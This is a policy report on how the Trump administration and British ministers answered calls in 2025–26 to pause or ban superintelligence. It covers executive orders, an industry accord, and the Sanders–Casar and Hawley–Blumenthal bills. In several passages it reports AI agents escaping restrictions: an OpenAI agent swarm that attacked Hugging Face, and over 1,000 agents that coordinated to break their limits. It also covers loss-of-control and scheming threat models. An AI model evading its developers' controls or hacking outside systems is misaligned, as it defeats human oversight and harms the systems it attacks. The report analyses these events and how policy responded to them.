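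The word "demonstrable" could matter a good deal. Testers can ask a model how to make a pathogen and show that its advice is useful, but they cannot show in the same way that a future model would escape human control. The instruction does not forbid research on that problem, but an official who wanted to drop it could have cited the word as a reason.

### What the Action Plan kept

The White House published *Winning the Race*, the plan that Order 14179 required, on 23 July 2025. The law firm Skadden told its clients in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan focused on deregulation, permits, government purchasing and export controls. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser; David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. "The AI race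 is America's to win," they wrote, in the copy Chiang reproduces on a personal website.

Two of the plan's recommendations would have fitted easily into a Biden document. One is for the renamed centre to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. The other is for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Control means methods for keeping a system within set limits even when it doesn't behave as its makers intended. The plan could not fund any of this, so the research depended on agencies' budgets.

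The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the plan. The officials came closest to the subject in their case for interpretability research, where they conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The pause letter's signatories had started from much the same observation, but the officials concluded that unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and they wanted to understand the models so that the government could rely on them more.

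The AI Action Plan's introduction also includes a promise to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which is broad enough to include loss of control but does not commit anyone to looking for it. The plan does not mention superintelligence either. *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (Insurance Journal, 2025) criticised the plan for leaving out how more advanced systems would worsen the "Black Box problem", the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. That criticism is slightly unfair, given the plan's interpretability programme, but the plan's readers would not learn from it that companies were trying to build machines far more capable than people.

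Anthropic, whose staff talk about catastrophic risk more than most, welcomed the AI Action Plan's emphasis on "strengthening safety testing and security coordination". The White House included this praise in its press release *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). The press release is poor evidence that the plan was good, but it does suggest that the administration saw no need to hide safety testing from its supporters.

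Washington dropped the compulsory part of Biden's policy and kept much of the voluntary part. Companies no longer faced a planned reporting requirement, but they could still have a federal laboratory test their models. As under Biden, the government could not halt the training of a model that failed a test.

### The fight over state laws

With no general AI law from Congress, American states had begun to regulate AI themselves. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. People called this a moratorium, which was confusing because it would have paused the regulation of AI rather than its development. In *AI #117*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described it as a moratorium on "any and all state bills about AI" and suggested that Congress might try the same with state laws that restrict the supply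 of electricity.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision. The margin is weak evidence of senators' views on superintelligence, because those who had objected talked mainly about children's safety, musicians' rights over their voices, and states' right to govern themselves. Several had been negotiating a shorter version until the day before. Still, the vote was a heavy defeat for an idea that the administration supported, in a chamber that the president's party controlled.

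The administration's Action Plan also recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. In the autumn, House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach a similar bar on state AI rules to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December.

Meanwhile, California adopted the kind of law that Washington no longer wanted. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. The largest of these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's or user's control and thereby contributing to mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage. The law does not prohibit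 building such a model, but it explicitly covers loss of control, which Congress had not done in any statute.

Trump responded to the states on 11 December with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on the list risked losing some federal broadband money. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions such as child safety. Trump opened the order by recalling that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry", a stronger charge than he had made in January. Vance had also used the verb "paralyze" in Paris.

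James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the order an "outrageous betrayal" of states that had acted while Congress stalled (Steyer (2025), in *Comment on Executive Order*). Its legal effect was limited, because only a court or Congress can cancel a state law. The Future of Life Institute, which opposed the policy, later called the order "fairly weak" without Congress and noted that the White House had gone back to ask Congress for the law (*Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations*). New York's governor signed an act similar to California's before the end of December, and California's took effect on 1 January 2026.

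The historian Niall Ferguson wrote that the US government had "resisted state initiatives and punted responsibility to Congress" (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). This is accurate for 2025, when the administration tried to remove state rules without first proposing a national rule for frontier AI.

### Vance's answer on a pause

Vance gave the closest thing to a direct official answer about a halt in an interview with Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, published on 21 May 2025 (Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*). Douthat had earlier hosted Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, on his podcast. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and people may lose control of the result. Vance volunteered that he had read it.

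Douthat asked whether the US government would be capable of "taking a pause" if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He set aside the "ultimate Skynet scenario" and mentioned the arms race as an obstacle. Vance replied that he did not know. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Americans might then, he said, find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

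He then brought up the Pope, saying that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on the changes AI would bring, but the Church was. This was an odd thing for a vice president to say about national security, and it moved the conversation away from what his government would do. But he had already answered the question by accepting the premise that AI might start to escape control and giving a reason why his government might be unable to act on it.

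Mowshowitz thought Vance's answer was better than expected, and read it as an opening bid to pause if it was necessary and China did too. Vance did not go that far. He raised a doubt about China without saying he would seek an agreement to settle it. Douthat also had not asked whether the government *should* pause, or whether it should forbid superintelligence before anything went wrong. Still, nobody else at that level of the administration discussed a pause so openly in 2025.

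### Kratsios at the UN

Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee on 10 September 2025 that the Action Plan was "a giant leap" for American AI dominance (Kratsios (2025), in *AI’ve Got a Plan*). Two weeks later he spoke at the UN Security Council. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which requested an international agreement, had appeared that week.

Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He wanted independent nations to cooperate as they saw fit instead. This was the clearest refusal that any American official gave that year, and it ruled out more than an international ban, since a body that only inspected frontier models would also be a form of global governance. But Kratsios was objecting to the means, and he did not say whether some kinds of AI were too dangerous to build. His objection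 would not apply to a ban that Congress passed for the United States alone, or to a deal made directly between Washington and Beijing.

The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty against biological weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance. So the administration was open to international checks on a dangerous technology, but it proposed them for pathogens and not for AI.

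### The reply to the superintelligence statement

The White House appears not to have answered the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025. Two web searches found no formal reply, though they could have missed a remark at a briefing. Several comments that look like replies came earlier and were not about the statement. Kratsios had already dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before the statement, as Transformer reported. Both comments were good guides to what the administration would probably have said.

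One serving adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who worked on AI policy in the White House, did respond to the statement. He endorsed Dean Ball's criticism of it and called it a "Stop AI" letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Mowshowitz objected that Krishnan was equating a refusal to build superintelligence with stopping all AI. The objection is fair, since the signatories had asked for a prohibition on only one kind of system. It is harder to say how much other research a government would have to restrict to enforce that prohibition. Krishnan may have had this in mind, but he would need more than the label to make that argument.

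Ball, who had helped to write the Action Plan, had left the White House in August and spoke for himself when he called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that any version concrete enough to put into practice "would not feel nice to sign". It would require a body with the power to stop everyone in the world from building superintelligence, and he found that prospect alarming in itself. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Ball nonetheless thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years.

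Silence was reasonable for the White House if it hoped the story would pass, and the statement was not addressed to it in particular. Some signatories were awkward for it to argue with, including Steve Bannon, whom Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) identified as Trump's former aide, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who had been among Trump's earliest supporters. According to Transformer, almost three quarters of Americans in the poll released with the statement supported strong regulation of AI, and 5% wanted none.

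### An exaggerated danger, or a worse one in China?

The evidence that officials simply thought the danger overblown is strongest for Sacks. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). The pessimists had predicted that one leading model would improve itself rapidly, leave the others behind and become a superintelligence. Sacks argued that rival companies' models were instead performing at similar levels. He was roughly correct at the time, but this is little evidence of how far all the companies might get, because several could approach superintelligence at about the same time.

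Sacks did fear that AI would bring political control. The title of Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* sums up his view. He thought state laws on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to build ideology into their models. This fits the January and December orders, and it would explain why the administration focused so much on state laws unrelated to superintelligence. Vance, too, told Douthat that he expected "a relatively slow pace of change", at least in the economy.

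But a belief that there is no danger can't be the whole explanation. The administration asked DARPA to study how to control AI systems, and Vance worried in the same interview that the world might soon have no cybersecurity.

The second reading is that officials saw some danger but thought falling behind China was worse. The best evidence is Vance's reply about a pause, because he gave China as his reason when asked directly. In Paris he had warned other countries that buying technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Sacks told Bloomberg Television in October that China was the main competitor and that "we want to do everything we can to win" (Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025)).

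He said this to defend himself against people who thought him soft on Beijing, and they had a point. In July 2025 the administration reversed its own ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Chips are among the main things Chinese developers lack. A government that feared a Chinese lead in AI above everything else would probably not have allowed these sales, though Sacks's side argued, coherently, that it was better to keep China dependent on American technology.

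The timing makes it hard to attribute the turn to deregulation mainly to alarm about China. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI six months before DeepSeek released R1, the model that convinced many Americans that China was close behind. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the day of the repeal, and the stock market did not react until a week later. China had been a theme of American technology policy for years, so it may well have played some part, but competition with China became the standard argument against slowing down only after the administration had started to deregulate.

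The two readings probably describe different people. Sacks and Kratsios talked as though the catastrophe was imaginary, and Vance as though it was possible but America could not risk being the only one to stop. Someone trying to change the policy might persuade Sacks and Kratsios with new evidence that AI was escaping human control, but Vance had already granted that possibility and would need some assurance about China.

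Public statements combined these arguments. In January 2026, Sacks warned that America could lose the AI race because of too much "pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). On that view, fear of AI could itself help China win.

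## How did Washington respond as calls for a halt grew in 2026?

In 2026 the Trump administration acted against one company's AI models but still refused to adopt general rules, even when the heads of leading AI companies asked for more oversight. By autumn it had collected new voluntary promises and given AI a new official name. No senior administration official appears to have supported a ban on superintelligence.

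### The scare over Mythos

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and chose not to release it broadly. Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, reports that the Future of Life Institute argued the model could have "wreaked havoc on the internet" and that only this decision had prevented it. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it had reason to put the danger strongly. But once it became clear that such models could threaten the financial system, Trump voiced some support for a "kill switch", a way to shut down an AI system.

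On 4 May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order to create an "AI working group", which could oversee the testing of powerful systems before their release. The institute's Anthony Aguirre called the idea "enormously encouraging" and took it as recognition that big technology companies cannot regulate themselves. A news report about an unsigned order was weak evidence that the White House had accepted this.

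Trump signed an order on AI in June, more than 16 months after he revoked Biden's, and it kept oversight voluntary. The order may have kept the working group in some form, but not the review "with real teeth" that Aguirre hoped for.

The administration was much tougher on Anthropic itself. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the government stalled the release of Mythos (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). The Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also mentions a temporary ban on one of the company's more advanced models. No earlier American action against a frontier model seems to have gone as far. But these measures are hard to treat as a policy on dangerous AI, because the administration and Anthropic were on bad terms anyway.

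Holding up a release, like the pre-release checks of 2023, also gives no protection against a model that becomes dangerous inside the company.

### Trump's answer to the company leaders

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. His main reasons were AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed over the weekend, writing that competition could not justify "recklessness", and Elon Musk also supported them.

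These industry leaders wanted a slower pace and more government oversight, not a ban on superintelligence. Altman said the companies would need the government's help with "international coordination". In 2025 officials could present a slowdown as something outsiders wanted to impose on American industry, but now some of the most prominent people in that industry were asking for one.

Trump played down the need for safety checks on Sunday, telling reporters he did not want to fall behind China. On Monday he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. He added that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and that his administration had already stopped some of them from doing bad or potentially bad things. He also claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against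 AI and data centres that pleased only China. In another post that day, he said people were worried only because America was so far ahead, and told them not to "kill the Golden Goose".

The talk of a conspiracy is not an argument, but the rest amounts to a reasoned rejection. Trump's reasons were competition with China, the economic value of AI, and the powers he already had. The first is weaker than it sounds if America leads "by a lot", as he claimed, because a country with a long lead can afford a short slowdown. (It could not afford a permanent one if China carried on. China's foreign ministry also criticised the calls to slow down that day.)

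The claim about a strong president roughly describes what happened with Mythos, when the government stepped in even though it had no general rule about such models. A president can act faster than a regulator and does not need to define superintelligence first.

But the president has to find out in time, and Trump had cancelled the reporting rule through which officials would have learned about the largest training runs. Companies may not know what their own systems are doing either. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had got onto the internet and were coordinating to break its restrictions, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A president who depends on the company for information would have heard even later. Trump's term also ends in January 2029, and companies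 will presumably keep building more capable models after that.

David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI czar, objected on different grounds, arguing that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI themselves without a regulatory framework. His argument does not account for the fact that each man can slow down only his own company, not the other's, Google's or Meta's.

### What did the companies sign?

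Two weeks later, on 29 September, technology executives met at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Nvidia was included because it sells the chips that much of the industry depends on, although it also trains models. Microsoft and Amazon, which both joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, are not listed as signatories. Microsoft had published its own code of conduct on human control of AI on the day of Trump's post.

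The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Basu mentions outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also lists internal controls, and the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) refers to both internal and external reviews. The four layers may be company staff who control a model, internal auditors who check the staff, outside evaluators who check both, and a board that oversees them all, but this is a guess based on these descriptions.

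Several layers of checks are better than one, because a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. They work less well if the same executives control every layer. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI's internal control worked to the extent that somebody raised the alarm, and the failure came higher up. Independent board members or an outside evaluator might have made a difference, but only if someone had been required to act on their findings.

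Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. A company that dismissed its outside evaluators next year would break a promise to the president without breaking a law or owing a fine. It might still hesitate, because this administration has already shown with Anthropic that it can make trouble for a company that displeases it, though that kind of pressure depends a great deal on the president's mood.

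The new accord seems to say more about who checks a model than the Seoul commitments of 2024 did, but less about what happens if a model fails. The Seoul commitments included a promise to stop in extreme cases. Press accounts of the new accord do not mention any test result that would oblige a company to stop.

The accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which Basu takes to leave room for a tougher federal regime. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance spoke that day about the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. That preference is a better guide to the administration's intentions than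 the accord's reference to future laws.

The accord mainly substitutes for the oversight that company leaders had requested. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", but the companies did not agree to any limit on how capable their systems could become.

### Renaming AI

The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to Mills's *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Trump had told the UN General Assembly about the new name a week earlier, when it could have been taken as mere rhetoric.

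An executive order cannot change an act of Congress, and Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer who advises companies on AI and privacy, explains in *AI by any other name?* that this order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. In a law passed in January 2021, Congress defined artificial intelligence as, roughly, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. That definition covers spam filters, so federal documents will call them "Super Intelligence" if agencies simply replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term.

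Trump also called on Congress to put the new term into law and gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The draft was due on 28 November, but it is unclear whether Kratsios delivered it. A broad definition would cover even spam filters, while a narrow one would exclude most of what agencies now have to call Super Intelligence.

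The order makes it harder to argue about banning superintelligence, mostly because such a ban is now harder to propose clearly. Before September, someone who proposed a ban had to explain how superintelligence differed from the AI that people already use. Now the federal government officially uses almost the same word for both. A voter who hears that a senator wants to "ban super intelligence" could reasonably think this means banning ChatGPT. An official who has not considered the systems that worry the campaigners could declare that America will never give up super intelligence. Krishnan had already blurred the distinction in 2025 by labeling the *Statement on Superintelligence* "Stop AI".

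The order seems most likely to be another of Trump's renamings, as in the headline of Stanciuc's article, "First a gulf, then a lake, now a technology". Basu also thinks Trump increasingly regards American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and a grander name would suit that. There is no good evidence that he meant to confuse anyone.

The order does less damage to legislation, because a bill can define its own terms. The Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit "artificial superintelligence", and a court would apply the bill's definition, whatever agencies call their software. If Congress accepted both proposals, federal law would encourage "Super Intelligence" while imposing prison sentences for violating the ban on "artificial superintelligence".

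As a result, the word "superintelligence" in a federal document published after 29 September 2026 is no longer evidence that its writers were thinking about machines far more capable than people.

### A bill to test the largest models

Members of Congress started writing about superintelligence before the president did. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, planned to introduce a bill on 29 September 2025 for a federal programme to evaluate the risks of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025). They introduced it as planned, three weeks before the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared.

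Their bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. The summary on congressdocket lists 15 defined terms, several of which come from the debate about loss of control. An "adverse AI incident" includes a loss-of-control scenario and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives people while pursuing its own aims. "Artificial superintelligence" covers systems that can operate on their own for long periods and outperform people at thinking.

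The bill gives the Department of Energy 90 days to set up the evaluation programme. The choice makes some sense, since the department's laboratories look after America's nuclear weapons and have experience of testing dangerous things in secret. Developers would have to disclose in detail how they designed and trained a model. Under the text on congress.wiki, nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

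A company that broke the law all year would face a minimum fine of $365 million. A company the size of OpenAI, which was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion in September 2026, could treat that minimum as a business expense, although a court could impose more. Compliance also seems to mean taking part in the evaluation, so a company that did badly might still be free to deploy.

The bill, which has not become law, would require the department to work out options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, including nationalisation. It would not prohibit superintelligence. It is still a striking proposal for a Republican senator to support, and it would require the executive branch to study a question that the White House did not address that autumn.

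### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

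The bill's definition appears to have changed between those dates. The summary that Sanders and Casar released first covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill as introduced covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Stan's account is the better guide to the current proposal, which is much narrower than the first summary suggested. The earlier definition might have covered some models already on sale.

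Under a second test, a system also counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whether or not it beats people at most tasks. A model that was mediocre at law and poetry but brilliant at hacking and making viruses might qualify. The drafters evidently thought that general ability was an imperfect measure of danger.

Both tests depend on what a finished system can do, which developers often learn only after training. They can calculate the amount of computation in advance, so the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. A computing cluster just large enough to fall under Biden's reporting rule could in theory perform that many operations in about 28 hours, so the pause would cover many models that nobody considers superintelligent.

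The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Presidents who dislike regulation often leave posts at regulatory agencies empty, but here an empty post would prolong the pause, so a president who wanted AI development to resume would have a strong reason to fill the department quickly.

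The new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as ignoring a command to shut down, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence built anyway. Even a rich company could not treat the penalties as a business expense. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business.

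The Sanders–Casar ban goes further than the conditional prohibition proposed in the October 2025 statement. The ban has no conditions for lifting it, so a later Congress would have to repeal it.

Sanders and Casar also tried to address the objection about China. Their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, and to use tools such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Sanders pointed out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev (quoted in Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). But the domestic ban would take effect even without an international agreement, so the promise to negotiate would only partly reassure someone who shares Vance's worry that America might stop and China might not.

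Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. On the day Sanders announced his bill, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House, a sign of what the two parties could agree on. It would direct a federal standards agency to publish guidelines on using AI agents safely. Common Dreams noted that organisations would be free to ignore them. Voluntary guidelines were close to what the administration preferred.

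### Did Congress get an answer?

Members of Congress may have asked administration officials, in hearings or letters, whether the government would prohibit superintelligence, but any such exchange has attracted little notice. AI experts spoke at a briefing Sanders held for senators on 16 September, but they could not commit the government to anything.

Part of the reason is constitutional. British ministers sit in Parliament and must regularly answer members' questions on subjects the members choose. American cabinet officers do not sit in Congress and appear when a committee invites or subpoenas them. The majority party decides whom to call, and each member usually gets only a few minutes. A senator who wants to force a response is more likely to write a bill, and an administration can wait to respond until the bill looks likely to pass.

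The White House does not seem to have replied to the Sanders–Casar bill directly. Trump posted on 14 September, 11 days after Sanders announced the bill, but he was attacking Amodei and the calls for guardrails. Vance spoke on 29 September, six days after the sponsors introduced it. His remarks imply a rejection, because he would rather not regulate AI companies and so presumably opposes a bill that could imprison their staff. The administration instead offered the accord signed that day. It did not say whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence. This silence is more telling than the one in October 2025, because the proposal was now in a bill before Congress, with a sponsor in each chamber.

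Sanders thought Trump took this attitude because he had "very little understanding" of the issue and was mainly concerned about the economic effects of a slowdown. The post about the golden goose supports at least the second part of that explanation.

### From October to the new Congress

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Like the working group that the White House was considering in May, it brings senior officials together to deal with AI. Its membership suggests a focus on espionage, security and the economy. Given the new vocabulary, the name does not show that the group was set up to deal with superintelligence in the older sense.

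It appears to be the administration's last major step on the subject before December. Trump does not seem to have withdrawn his remark about guardrails, and there is no sign that the United States has replied publicly to Andy Burnham's proposal to pursue AI safety through the G20, the group of large economies.

The bigger change came in the November midterms, when voters gave Democrats both houses of Congress. They take control when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so Hawley and Blumenthal, and Sanders and Casar, will have to reintroduce theirs.

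A Democratic majority would not necessarily support a ban. Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed voluntary guidelines. Governors Gavin Newsom of California and Wes Moore of Maryland, Democrats whom Cappelletti discussed as possible presidential candidates, responded to the September alarm with measures to oversee or regulate AI companies rather than prohibit superintelligence. Even if the party united behind Sanders, Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

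However, Democrats will control the committees from January. Their chairs can then call Kratsios or Clayton to testify under oath and ask whether the United States would prohibit the development of superintelligence, though they may first have to explain which kind of superintelligence they mean.

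## How did British ministers answer Parliament's questions about a ban?

From the summer of 2025 to the spring of 2026, members of both Houses of Parliament repeatedly asked ministers about superintelligence. No minister said whether the government would support or oppose a ban. The ministers' replies were often detailed, but they were mostly about testing, existing regulators and economic growth.

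### The bill that did not appear

Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to the House of Lords Library, the new government repeated the promise in that month's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. Such a law would have given Parliament a bill to debate. Even if the bill had not mentioned superintelligence, a member who wanted a prohibition could have proposed it as an amendment and tried to force a vote.

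Ministers kept postponing the first step, a public consultation. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, said it would come "in due course". On 29 April Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that the government was still committed to legislation, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes Hansard, the official record of debates. In June the government told peers it hoped to "launch a public consultation before the end of the year", according to Westminster Brief, a similar site. A member of the Lords then asked for the exact date of the consultation on superintelligence models. Vallance replied in writing, promising a consultation "later this year" but giving no date (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

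The year ended without a bill. On 3 December Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, told a Commons committee that she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act, rather than "a big all-encompassing bill".

In February 2025 Britain had also declined, along with the United States, to sign the closing declaration of the Paris summit. Lord Effingham, a Conservative peer, asked why. Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, replied that the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that it "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (Twycross, 2025). Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

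The British government objected that the text included too little on security, whereas Vance had said in Paris that governments worried too much about safety. Britain's refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence that it opposed limits on AI, although members of the Lords later cited it as a sign that Britain had given up its leading role. Twycross also repeated that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation".

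### Who was asking?

Many of the questions came from legislators working with ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence because it could escape human control and cause human extinction. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties supported the group. Alex Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that it had more than 125 supporters in Parliament by the summer of 2026. Pinsent Masons reported that ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence.

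These figures do not show how many legislators wanted a ban. The statement they supported, quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, asked the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The article, by a Labour parliamentarian, went further and called for a law making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with the AI Security Institute as the likely regulator. Other supporters may have wanted only what the manifesto had promised. Even 125 supporters would be fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses.

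ControlAI also helped with the debates. Lord Fairfax of Cameron and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who secured the two Lords debates described below, both thanked it for its support. Other speakers drew on its briefings, which is why so many speeches contained the same quotations from company executives.

### Written questions in 2025

A government has the most time to think when it answers written questions. After a member submits one, officials draft a reply and a minister approves it. The replies about superintelligence took between one and two weeks.

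On 24 October 2025, two days after the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Conservative peer Baroness Eaton asked whether the government had assessed the risk that superintelligent AI poses to national security. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who answers for the technology department in the Lords, replied on 7 November, in an answer available on Parallel Parliament. She wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". "Their" also refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches human ability. She said the AI Security Institute was gathering evidence on such risks, including "the potential for loss of control presented by autonomous systems".

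Eaton had asked a yes-or-no question, but Lloyd did not say whether anyone had done the assessment. Her reply seems to be about the closest the government has come to answering the October statement, though neither she nor Eaton mentioned it.

Another member asked on 29 October what powers over dangerous superintelligent AI the government was considering for its planned law. In the answer on Parallel Parliament, Lloyd did not name any powers, but again said that superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that the government would take further steps where required.

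Ministers repeatedly used the sentence about debate and uncertainty. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, used it on 3 December in reply to a question on Parallel Parliament about monitoring and regulating superintelligence. Lloyd used it again on 17 December, when Lord Robathan asked what assessment the government had made of the risks. In January Narayan used a version that mentioned only AGI. Departments routinely reuse approved wording, and in this case the government officially concedes that superintelligence is possible and lists loss of control among the risks it studies. But ministers gave much the same wording in reply to questions about risk assessments, regulation and safety mechanisms, so it was not written to answer any of them in particular.

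Ministers also said that existing regulators would deal with AI where people use it. This was a poor answer to a 4 November question about AI systems that can develop or modify their own programming. Narayan wrote in the reply on Parallel Parliament that regulation should apply at the point of use for "the vast majority of AI systems". But a company's AI could design its own successor before anyone outside the company had used either. "Vast majority" allows for exceptions, most obviously frontier models. Ministers used this or similar wording for months without saying what rules the exceptions would face.

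An MP had also asked whether the government would assess the effect of requiring developers to test superintelligence models before deployment. In his answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan instead described the current arrangement, under which the institute already tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers.

On 17 December he gave a somewhat more direct answer about AI that might evade human control. He wrote that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention".

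None of these written questions was about whether the government would ban superintelligence, so ministers were not deflecting when they did not say whether it would. From December, legislators asked ministers in person to ban it.

### Westminster Hall, 10 December

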